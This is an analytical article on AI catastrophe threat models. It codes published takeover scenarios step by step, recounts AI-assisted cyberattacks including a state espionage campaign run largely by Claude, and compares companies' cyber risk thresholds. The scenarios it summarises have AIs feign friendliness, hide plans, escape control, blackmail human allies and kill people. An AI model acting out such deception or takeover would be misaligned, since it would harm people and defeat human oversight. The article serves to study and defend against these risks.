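# Ordinary institutional weaknesses and novel capabilities in AI catastrophe scenarios

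## What counts as an ordinary weakness and what counts as a novel capability

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how an advanced AI system, or people using one, could harm a whole society or all of humanity. Researchers, AI companies and governments write such scenarios to work out what to guard against. In some of them, the AI does things that no attacker has ever done, such as inventing a new class of weapon or finding unknown flaws in much of the world's software within days. In most recorded break-ins, the intruder logs in with a stolen password, exploits a software flaw that somebody should have fixed months earlier, or gets help from an employee who has more access than the job requires.

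People who work on security disagree about how much attention each kind of route deserves. Some think dramatic new abilities get too much attention and institutions would do better to fix the failings they already know about. Others answer that the records are of human attackers with human limits, and that a more capable attacker may not behave like them. The disagreement matters in practice because an institution has to split one security budget between the two.

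### Terms

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by which routes, and against which defences. The manager of a small clinic could write one by listing who might want the patient records, how each of them could get the records, and which locks and passwords stand in the way. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that the UK government commissioned, includes threat modeling among the practices useful for managing AI risk, according to a summary by the IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

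An attack route is one way of reaching a harmful goal, through steps that must all succeed. To sell the clinic's records, a thief has to get into the system, find the files, copy them and find a buyer. Getting in is called initial access, and the thief might do it through a receptionist's email account. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a door badge or a token (a string of characters that one program presents to another). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that exploited software flaws had recently overtaken stolen credentials as the most common form of initial access in Verizon's yearly study of data breaches.

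A known vulnerability is a software flaw that is public and usually has a fix. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists when an attacker uses it. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* uses the term "n-day" for a zero-day that has been made public. The danger from an n-day depends largely on how quickly people install the fix.

An insider is a person or AI system with legitimate access that could be used to cause harm, such as a cleaner with a master key. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also covers careless people, such as an employee who lets a stranger follow them through a secure door. CISA refers only to people, but one definition in NIST's *insider* entry refers to "an entity" inside the security perimeter, which is broad enough to include an AI agent, a program that can read files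 and run commands on an organisation's behalf. An expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* warned that organisations are giving such agents broad and often lasting permissions.

The usual remedy for excess access is least privilege: giving each person or program only the access its task needs. For example, a clinic's receptionist can see appointments but not diagnoses. NIST's *least privilege* entry includes processes that act for users, so the principle applies to AI agents too.

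A procurement gap is a failure to check who is buying, licensing or supplying something dangerous or trusted. For example, a wholesaler has a procurement gap if it ships controlled drugs to anyone with a clinic's letterhead. Displacement happens when an attacker switches to another route because the first has become harder, as when a burglar notices an alarm and tries the house next door.

An ordinary weakness is a known kind of flaw in how an institution works, such as reused passwords, software patched late, accounts with more access than they need, or orders that nobody checks. A novel capability is an ability beyond what past attackers have shown. A burglar who could open every front door in a city on the same night would have a novel capability, even if every door had a weak lock.

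### The weakness and the attacker

Discussions of AI often confuse weaknesses in a target's defenses with the abilities of the attacker. A weakness may be ordinary or previously unknown. Separately, an attacker's ability may lie within human experience or go beyond it in skill, speed, scale or autonomy (how much the attacker does without human direction). These two distinctions give four combinations of weakness and ability.

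| | Ability within human experience | Ability beyond human experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weakness | A thief logs in with a password that an employee reused | An AI system tries reused passwords and known vulnerabilities at thousands of institutions at once, with hardly any human direction |
| Previously unknown weakness | An intelligence service keeps a zero-day secret and uses it against a rival state | An AI system finds zero-days across much of the world's software faster than the makers can fix them |

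A zero-day on its own is not a sign of a novel capability, since human attackers use them too. People most often miss the combination of a superhuman attacker and ordinary weaknesses, because the word "superhuman" suggests superhuman methods. An attacker able to find a zero-day has little reason to use it where a reused password would work.

Two recent campaigns come near this combination. In one, between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use as firewalls, in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, found no sign that the attacker had exploited flaws in the devices. The attacker used commercial AI services to help scan for login pages exposed to the internet and try commonly reused passwords.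 AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and judged that a campaign of this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. The scale was therefore new for an attacker with such limited skill, though hardly new for humanity. When the attacker met a well-defended network, they looked for an easier target, which is a clear case of displacement.

The other campaign went further in speed and autonomy. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model against roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed successes. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at request rates that Anthropic called "physically impossible". The tools were overwhelmingly open-source programs of the kind security testers routinely use. Claude also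 found flaws in the targets' systems and wrote code to exploit them, so the campaign involved more than neglected passwords. It sometimes reported credentials that did not work. An attacker can be far faster than any human but less reliable than a competent one, which is a good reason to specify in a threat model which of skill, speed, scale and autonomy a scenario requires.

A single attack can also combine ordinary and unknown weaknesses. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using both a previously unknown flaw and credentials exposed on the public internet. So it makes more sense to classify each step of an attack separately than to classify the whole attack.

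A weakness can be ordinary even when the attacker exploiting it is not, and confusing the two commonly leads to mistaken conclusions. Basic security still matters against a very capable AI, because the AI may well get in through an ordinary weakness. And a long record of ordinary weaknesses does not show that future attackers will have ordinary abilities.

### Four stages of a catastrophe

Even a very successful break-in does not by itself cause a catastrophe. An attacker generally has to go through four stages: getting access, gathering resources, causing physical or social harm at scale, and keeping control afterwards. In a plot to black out a country for months, an engineer's stolen password gives access. The resources include further credentials, maps of the network and money to pay accomplices. Harm begins when the power fails, and control means preventing the grid's engineers from restoring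 supply within a few days, as they would after a storm. Some catastrophes do not require the last stage. An engineered disease, for example, could go on killing after its makers lost control of it.

Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign divides it into six phases, from choosing targets, through reconnaissance, exploitation and the collection of credentials and data, to writing handover notes. All six concern access and resources, so anyone who cites the campaign as evidence about catastrophe has to argue separately for harm and control.

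The chance that the whole route succeeds is the product of the chances of its stages. Suppose that access has a 90 per cent chance of success and that the later stages, each given success in the one before, have chances of 50, 1 and 20 per cent. The whole route then succeeds 0.09 per cent of the time. Making access certain raises the figure only to 0.1 per cent, so easy break-ins do not by themselves make a catastrophe likely. But halving the chance of access halves the total, just as halving the chance of harm would. Ordinary defences at the first stage can therefore protect against a novel capability at the third, provided the attacker has no other way in.

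### Movie-plot threats

The complaint that planners prefer dramatic scenarios predates the current debate about AI. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), the American security writer Bruce Schneier objected that US officials were defending against particular plots, such as anthrax from crop dusters, instead of against terrorism in general. He coined the term "movie-plot threat", which he defined in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) as "an overly specific attack scenario".

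Schneier argued that defending against one plot "only works if we guess right". If a government spends billions on protecting subways and the terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. The subway guards may even be the reason the terrorists choose the bus. Schneier wanted more spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is. The 2008 Mumbai attacks seemed to confirm the point about drama. The attackers had needed only training, guns and grenades, and Schneier wrote that "low-tech is very effective".

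A column by Schneier, quoted by Boing Boing (2009), attributes the success of the attacks of 11 September 2001 to poor coordination and control inside the FBI, along with some luck for the attackers. It rejects the opposing view that the attacks were a failure of imagination. On that view, defenders fail because they do not imagine enough, so it makes sense to ask science-fiction writers for ideas, as US officials did.

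Schneier's argument was about human terrorists, and it only partly applies to AI. His warning against guessing one plot still holds, since a more capable attacker has more plots to choose from. His observation that simple methods are usually enough for attackers is less useful for predicting what a much more capable attacker could add to them. Schneier does not dismiss that possibility. In *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) called the July intrusion "really impressive cyberoffense work".

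### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, brought a related complaint against research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. They thought the field too absorbed in spectacular causes and too little interested in the conditions that let a cause do its damage. From disaster studies they took a formula:

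Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness inside human social, political, economic or legal systems, and exposure is where the two meet. For example, an earthquake is a hazard, and buildings that collapse when shaken are vulnerable. They are exposed if they stand in an earthquake zone. The "attack surface" in computer security is similar to exposure. CISA's *Explore Terms* glossary defines it as the set of ways an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage.

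Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the formula to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They use the multiplication sign only to indicate that the factors interact, so numbers should not be put directly into the formula. It is useful for showing that defenders can intervene in several places. A company worried about leaks through its suppliers can choose more trustworthy suppliers (less hazard), keep them out of the rooms that hold sensitive data (less exposure), or encrypt the data (less vulnerability). They also describe a version that divides the product by the ability to cope, so that good recovery lowers the risk as well.

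In these terms, a novel capability makes the hazard worse, while ordinary weaknesses are mostly matters of vulnerability and exposure. Liu and colleagues trace some vulnerabilities to omission, negligence or intention, and others to being human. An intelligence service that finds a zero-day in infrastructure software and tells nobody is keeping a vulnerability open on purpose. Liu and colleagues accept that superhuman intelligence might be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but deny that it is necessary.

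They also allow an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings unliveable. Much of the disagreement over AI threat models is about whether a highly capable AI is more like that experiment or more like an earthquake, in which building codes save lives.

### Three meanings of "overweight"

Critics who say that a threat model overweights novel capabilities may be judging the attention these capabilities get against their frequency, their expected harm, or the value of extra prevention. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. The value of extra prevention depends on how much harm the next dollar would avert.

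Schneier, in *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian*, relies on how often threats occur, with examples such as Canadians' fear of decapitation on intercity buses after one gruesome case. His separate argument about subways and buses is stronger. It concerns the value of extra prevention and would hold even if attacks on subways were common. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that blocking one path to catastrophe may barely change the chance of catastrophe.

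A hypothetical hospital shows how the meanings differ. Each year it suffers ten intrusions through stolen passwords, each costing $100,000, for an expected loss of $1 million. It also faces a one-in-1,000 yearly chance that an AI-assisted attacker will use a zero-day to corrupt its drug-dosing system, which would cost $2 billion in deaths, lawsuits and closure, for an expected loss of $2 million. The hospital gives the two risks equal attention in its threat model.

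The dosing attack gets far too much attention for its frequency, since password intrusions are 10,000 times as common, but too little for its expected harm, which is two-thirds of the total. Suppose the hospital has another $100,000 a year to spend. It already requires a second proof of identity at login, so further work on passwords would prevent only one intrusion in twenty and save $50,000. Having pharmacists manually check unusual doses would cut the chance of the dosing disaster by a quarter and save $500,000. The extra money should therefore go to the pharmacists' check, an ordinary remedy for the rare threat that requires no knowledge of the zero-day.

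If the best available check cut the chance of disaster by only 1 per cent, it would save $20,000, and passwords would be the better purchase even though the dosing attack had twice the expected harm. The result depends just as much on the one-in-1,000 estimate, which can't be calculated from past intrusions because the attack has never happened. If the chance were one in 100,000, the pharmacists' check would save $5,000 a year.

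## Breaking published catastrophe scenarios into steps

The hospital's decision depended on a one-in-1,000 estimate for an attack that had never happened. A catastrophe scenario usually contains several such estimates, which are often hard to notice in a narrative. Splitting the scenario into steps separates those with a track record, such as deceiving an employee, from those without one, such as building a weapon that nobody has built before.

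### How to code a scenario

Coding a scenario means sorting its events into categories by fixed rules. The coder first lists every event that has to happen for the scenario to reach its ending and leaves out background detail. The coder then assigns each event to one of the four stages (access, resources, harm or control) and gives it one of three marks.

A step is ordinary if people have already done something like it, at a similar scale, through an ordinary weakness. Bribing a supplier's employee is an example. A step is novel if it would fail without a novel capability. A step is unspecified if the author gives a result without a method, as in "the AI escapes". If an author offers several methods, the step is ordinary when at least one ordinary method would be enough by itself, because an attacker needs only one.

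If a novel step relies on an ordinary weakness, the coder should note the weakness next to the mark, because ordinary defences may still stop that step.

The steps describe how an attack would happen rather than why, so the coding takes for granted two large assumptions, that somebody builds the AI and that it, or whoever controls it, wants to cause harm.

### One scenario in ten steps

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay by the American writer Holden Karnofsky, is a good practice text because it spells out more steps than most. Karnofsky asks what AIs with roughly human abilities could do if a great many of them cooperated against humanity. His scenario doesn't require superintelligence, meaning abilities vastly beyond those of humans.

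Karnofsky estimates the number of AIs from the computation needed to train the first such system. He assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for one year, equal to 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about five billion.

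| | Step | Stage | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies put AIs to work throughout the economy, perhaps in charge of robots and weapons | Access | Ordinary | Institutions often grant more access than a task needs |
| 2 | The AIs find security holes in the servers they run on | Access | Ordinary | Competent people already find many such holes |
| 3 | The AIs multiply to hundreds of millions or more | Resources | Novel | No attacker has had a workforce of that size |
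| 4 | They agree on a plan and hide it until they can win | Resources | Novel | No conspiracy of that size has stayed secret |
| 5 | They recruit human allies with lies, blackmail and promises | Resources | Ordinary | Spies and criminals recruit people in these ways |
| 6 | The allies rent servers and buy property for a headquarters | Resources | Ordinary | Sellers often fail to check who the real customer is |
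| 7 | The AIs earn money from trading and research | Resources | Ordinary | People do this already |
| 8 | The headquarters stays hidden, or grows too dangerous to attack | Resources | Unspecified | Karnofsky explains how to hide servers but not weapons factories |
| 9 | The AIs defeat the world's armed forces | Harm | Novel | All the suggested methods go beyond past attacks |
| 10 | They prevent humanity from recovering | Control | Unspecified | The essay has the AIs out-resource humans but does not follow them further |

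For step 9, Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could use overwhelming amounts of military equipment, hack computer systems worldwide, deploy very powerful weapons such as engineered diseases, or combine these methods. They might also work with manufacturers to put hidden back doors into large numbers of robots. The back doors would exploit an ordinary weakness, buyers' failure to inspect the robots properly, but nobody has ever used them to take over enough equipment to defeat an army.

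In Karnofsky's scenario, ordinary institutional weaknesses give the AIs a foothold, money and helpers. The scenario requires novel capabilities to explain the size of the AI workforce, its secrecy and its military victory.

The essay also describes a second version of the scenario, in which humans are cautious and run only a few AIs. A single AI then breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruits a few people and earns money to rent more computers. This AI cannot get started without breaking into servers, whereas in the first version companies have already let AIs operate throughout the economy, so breaking in is only one option among several. Well-secured servers would therefore help much more in the cautious version.

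### Where two coders could disagree

Another coder could reasonably mark step 3 as ordinary, because the company makes the copies itself, for profit, and the AIs don't have to attack anything. The same coder might mark step 7 as novel, because Karnofsky imagines the AIs' earnings growing into an economy at least as big as the human one.

The two coders would then agree on eight steps out of ten, which sounds better than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

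kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder marked five steps as ordinary, three as novel and two as unspecified. If they had assigned those labels at random in the same proportions, their expected agreement would have been 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent. They actually agreed on eight of the ten steps, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38), or about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This level of agreement is respectable, but basing a budget on the exact number of ordinary steps would be unwise.

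The number of steps also depends on how finely a coder divides the story. Splitting the recruitment of allies into finding, contacting and paying them, for example, adds two ordinary steps without changing the scenario. Asking whether a stage contains any novel step is therefore more useful than comparing totals.

Whether a step counts as novel also depends on the date, because what past attackers have shown changes every year. A coder who compared AIs only with earlier AIs would have marked step 2 as novel in 2022, but would have had to change the mark after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A threat model should therefore give the date of its comparison and say whether "past attackers" includes humans.

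### Seven scenarios compared

The seven scenarios below are public, describe a path from an AI to a global catastrophe, and each differ from the others in at least one major assumption. All are in English and by writers who take the danger seriously, so they may have similar blind spots. Anyone who thought of a workable plan might also decide not to publish it. The selection leaves out two long stories from 2025, Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and the story of an AI named Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

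The oldest scenario comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, divides it into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that gets better and better at improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and quickly becomes far more capable. Third, it plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people first to remove opposition. It may use any of six "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so any step that requires one depends by definition on a novel capability.

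*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the website Nintil, quotes a more concrete story that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2022. An AI gets access to the internet, emails designs to a firm that makes biological molecules to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix what arrives. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds self-copying machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. The scenario is very exotic, yet it depends on two ordinary things, a supplier that fills an order and a helper who doesn't know who is paying. The supplier's checks might miss a new design, but the plan would still fail if the order did not go through.

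*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a catastrophe with hardly any attacker. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what they want, such as less crime. Some of these systems come to seek influence, which they gain by being useful. After a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, automated systems start to fail together, and people cannot regain control. The early part of the story resembles what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

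*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed forecast written as a story, has two endings. In the deadlier one, as quoted in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

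The last two scenarios deliberately avoid exotic technology. *Set Sail For Fail?* rules out advanced nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion. Its AI is fast, remembers everything and plans better than people do. In one sketch, the AI uses a stolen identity to open a company, then poses as a reclusive engineer who has inherited money. It hires a chief of staff who never meets the supposed founder, and it invents colleagues on the company's chat system so that the real staff don't wonder how so few people get so much done. The company builds robots until its factory can run without people.

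*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a shorter scenario. An AI takes power in one country, for example through a puppet politician or a staged coup. It builds a robot economy there and then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

In the table, "mixed" means that a stage contains steps with different marks.

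| Scenario | Access | Resources | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 8* | Novel: superhuman hacking or persuasion | Novel: rapid self-improvement | Novel: superhuman technology | Unspecified |
| Yudkowsky, in *Set Sail For Fail?* | Unspecified | Mixed: an unchecked order and a bribe, then a new kind of factory | Novel: self-copying machines | Novel: machines that run on sunlight and air |
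| Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Ordinary: broad access and security holes | Mixed: human allies and rented servers, but a vast secret workforce | Novel: military victory | Unspecified |
| Christiano, in *What failure looks like* | Ordinary: institutions hand over decisions | Ordinary: systems gain influence by being useful | Unspecified: failures spread after a shock | Unspecified |
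| *AI 2027*, in *My response to AI 2027* | Ordinary: people deploy the AI widely | Novel: factories across whole regions in months | Novel: a dozen diseases at once | Novel: drones hunt down survivors |
| The robot company in *Set Sail For Fail?* | Ordinary: a stolen identity | Mixed: hired staff, then a factory without people | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* | Ordinary: a puppet politician or a coup | Novel: robots that build a whole economy | Novel: coordinated attacks worldwide | Novel: an economy without people |

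In five of the seven scenarios, access comes through ordinary weaknesses. At the harm stage, five scenarios require a novel ability and two don't specify the method. Critics can therefore be right both that attackers will probably get in by familiar means and that these stories depend on unproven weapons. The pattern at the harm stage partly reflects the writers' choice of subject, because a story about human extinction needs a very powerful weapon or a very long collapse.

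In the scenarios from Karnofsky, Christiano and *AI 2027*, people deploy the AI themselves, so it gets ordinary access without a break-in. A better firewall would not help much in these cases. The ordinary defence is least privilege, applied before the institution relies on the AI for everything.

Readers of *What failure looks like* had taken Christiano to mean a world without robot armies. Carl Shulman objected in a comment that any army worth having would be robotic by that point in the story, so AIs in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not match. On his reading, the harm stage depends on a novel capability. The text doesn't specify how the harm happens, which is the reason for the mark in the table.

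Several of the stories also leave out the step of overcoming other AIs, which a defender would want to see. *My response to AI 2027* asks what happens if both sides get AI superpowers, and calls the deadly diseases "far from the slam-dunk" that the forecast describes. *AI 2027* starts with one dominant American company, OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes that starting point by giving OpenBrain two rivals that lag only a month behind.

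Karnofsky argues that AIs owned by different companies would not keep one another in check if they all had goals different from humanity's and were willing to cooperate with one another. Defensive AIs therefore help only if they stay on the defenders' side. A scenario should specify whom each AI is loyal to, because its third and fourth stages may depend on this.

### Exotic technology as an illustration

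Many people stop reading when the story reaches the microscopic factory. Yudkowsky defends the story as a "lower-bound model", meaning the least that a very capable AI could do. If a human can think of one method that would work, a smarter agent can use it or find a better one. That the AI might prefer some other weapon is therefore no objection, but it would be a serious objection if the factory could not work, because a lower bound has to be something the AI could achieve.

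One way to test the defence is to remove the nanotechnology and see what else has to change. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists what nanotechnology contributes to the plot. It keeps the plan secret until the final strike and kills everyone before they can fight back. The AI can also build it within weeks, and then no longer needs people to keep the power on.

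Ordinary robots can take over only some of this work. They could eventually run power stations and mines, but other countries could see the robots being built and might attack. The essay suggests that construction might take around a year and names chip factories as the main difficulty. Other AIs could use the delay to take over countries of their own.

Even a year may be too little time to develop and build a new machine. The F-35 fighter jet took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and an AI could probably speed up design more easily than testing and construction. *Set Sail For Fail?* expresses doubt that anyone could develop good robots without trial and error and on-site experts.

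The defence that nanotechnology is only an illustration is therefore partly right. A catastrophe remains conceivable without it, but a replacement technology doesn't automatically provide the same secrecy and speed. In the robot version, defenders have many months to find a large and unusual building programme. A list of what a technology contributes to the scenario is more useful to defenders than an argument about whether the technology is possible. If the plan needs secrecy, for example, monitoring large purchases of chips and factory equipment helps against several versions of it.

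Authors also differ in how literally they want readers to take their scenarios. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano tells his audience that one could cut almost every single thing in the talk and still have some risk left. TakeOverBench, a website that links takeover stories to the AI abilities they require, presents *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* as one of many ways a takeover could happen. It says only that such a takeover becomes possible once AIs have the listed abilities.

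*AI 2027* is harder to defend as an illustration. It acknowledges that it describes only one of many possible futures, but it also says, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It builds its story from the present day by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". Someone who doubts the dozen diseases is therefore questioning a forecast, and it isn't enough to reply that the diseases stand for something else.

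### When nobody can describe a route

*Set Sail For Fail?* complains that writers on AI risk have said much more about why an AI might have bad goals than about how it would win. They often just assert that it would, mentioning nanotechnology, self-improvement or superhuman persuasion without tracing the steps. The essay makes an exception for Karnofsky, among others.

One reason for the silence may be what Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A person can be confident that a much stronger player will win without knowing how. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, will beat almost anyone, though its opponents often cannot predict its next move. If an advanced AI is like AlphaGo, listing its possible moves may seem a waste of time.

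Sceptics object that a failure to sketch even a rough route should lower everyone's confidence that one exists. Defenders of the AlphaGo view compare society to a large computer program. A security expert can look at such a program and be nearly sure it contains a serious flaw without being able to say where. Political institutions and economies are more complicated than any program, so they presumably have serious flaws too.

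The sceptics are right about the direction of the change. Its size depends on how likely people would be to find a route if there were one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of no sketch if a route exists ÷ chance of no sketch if none exists)

Suppose a reader starts out 50 per cent confident that a real route exists, which is odds of 1. The reader thinks experts would have an 80 per cent chance of sketching a real route if there were one, and a 10 per cent chance of producing something that merely looked workable if there were none. If the experts try and produce nothing that looks workable, the odds fall to 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, and the reader's confidence drops to 18 per cent.

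If the experts would find a real route only 15 per cent of the time, because seeing it takes a far better planner, the odds fall to 0.85 ÷ 0.9 and confidence drops only to 49 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well people can imagine what a more capable attacker would do.

*Set Sail For Fail?* suggests that whether strange routes to a goal can work depends on the subject. They turn up in software and games, where actions have strict and predictable effects. The makers of the Pegasus spyware, for instance, built a working computer inside an old image format and used it to take over phones. The essay is much more sceptical about a story in which an AI starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy, because the real world is too noisy for anyone to plan that far ahead.

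The essay also considers air conditioning, which nobody in the tenth century would have thought of as a way to cool a room. It responds that people today know the laws of physics roughly well enough to rule out surprises of that kind.

Another weakness of the comparison with software is that nobody has a record of civilisations with a flaw that let an attacker kill everyone. Security experts expect flaws in a large program because they have seen thousands in similar programs. The comparison therefore gives good reason to expect unknown ways into computer systems, but weaker reason to expect an unknown way of running mines and power stations without people. Failing to identify a method at the access stage of a threat model is thus much less reassuring than failing to identify one at the control stage.

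Trying to specify the missing steps in a scenario can be useful even if the attempt fails. *Set Sail For Fail?* considered whether an AI could copy itself across the internet and identified the AI's size as the obstacle. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. The essay concluded that protecting a small number of large data centres would matter more than protecting everyone's laptop. Reviewers replied that compression might shrink the models and that spreading the work across distant computers slows it less than the author had thought. The author conceded some of this. The discussion still produced a specific defence and some reasons to doubt it, which simply assuming that "the AI will find a way" would not have done.

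### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters for it. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one.

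In symbols, for any events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The same applies to the passage from *AI 2027*. An AI is less likely to kill most people in 2030 with a dozen diseases and a chemical trigger than to kill most people at all. Suppose a writer adds ten details to a basic claim, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the claim and the details before it. The full story is then about 11 per cent as likely as the basic claim (0.8^10 = 0.107).

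Details can still make a story more convincing, because they supply causes and help readers picture events. The invasion of Poland gave the forecasters a reason for the diplomatic break. One commenter under *What failure looks like* worried that a single vivid story would stick in readers' minds until they thought it was the main danger.

Exotic details can make a scenario seem less believable. *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes a complaint from 2013 that nanotechnology is both a "burdensome detail" and likely to make people dismiss the whole idea as absurd. A scenario with microscopic factories may therefore make people too sceptical of AI risk in general, while one with forged invoices and stolen passwords may seem likelier than it is. People who judge scenarios by how realistic they feel will tend to favour ordinary routes, regardless of the evidence for them.

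The fallacy is no reason to dismiss the general danger. Christiano writes that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and sees no conflict between this and serious concern. The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that at least one route succeeds. Seven independent routes with a 2 per cent chance each would give a total of 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13 per cent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes two routes in the usual argument. AIs take control either quickly, through extraordinary abilities, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources.

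However, published routes are rarely independent. If all seven needed robots that could keep the electricity on without human help, and the AI had only a 5 per cent chance of building them, the routes' combined probability could not exceed 5 per cent, however many more people proposed. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that such robots are necessary in any scenario where the AI kills everyone and goes on to rule the planet. They are unnecessary if the AI does not care about its own survival, or if it keeps people alive to do the work. A threat model that relies on the need for robots should therefore treat those two cases separately.

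## What official risk frameworks and capability tests measure

An AI company that promises to hold back dangerous models has to decide which abilities count as dangerous. The large companies publish these decisions in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. A typical framework lists a few kinds of severe harm, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which the company must add safeguards. If the thresholds covered only novel capabilities, a company could follow its framework and still release a model that did great damage by exploiting ordinary institutional weaknesses.

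The companies revise these documents often, so a threat model should state which version it relies on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI promised to extend it in an August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026 and the fifth version in under five months.

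OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), on 28 May to show how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the older document sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Cyber thresholds

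OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new attack strategies against such targets when given only a general goal.

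| Threshold | Unknown flaws | Hardened targets | Automating or scaling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Possible but not necessary | In one of the two examples | Yes, the main idea |
| OpenAI, Critical | In one of the two conditions | In both conditions | Yes, with little or no human help |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |

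OpenAI describes High capabilities as increasing existing dangers and Critical ones as creating a new kind of danger with "no ready precedent". This is close to the distinction between ordinary and novel routes to catastrophe. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical. It promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

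If a model could break into 100,000 clinics, schools and water utilities through reused passwords and old flaws, but failed against every well-defended target, it would probably count as High under OpenAI's framework because it would remove a limit on scale. It would not meet either condition for Critical, however much damage it could do. OpenAI justifies the stricter rule for Critical by saying that novel operations are generally the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". This is a good argument for military networks, where the easy ways in are already closed, but it is weaker for targets like the clinics.

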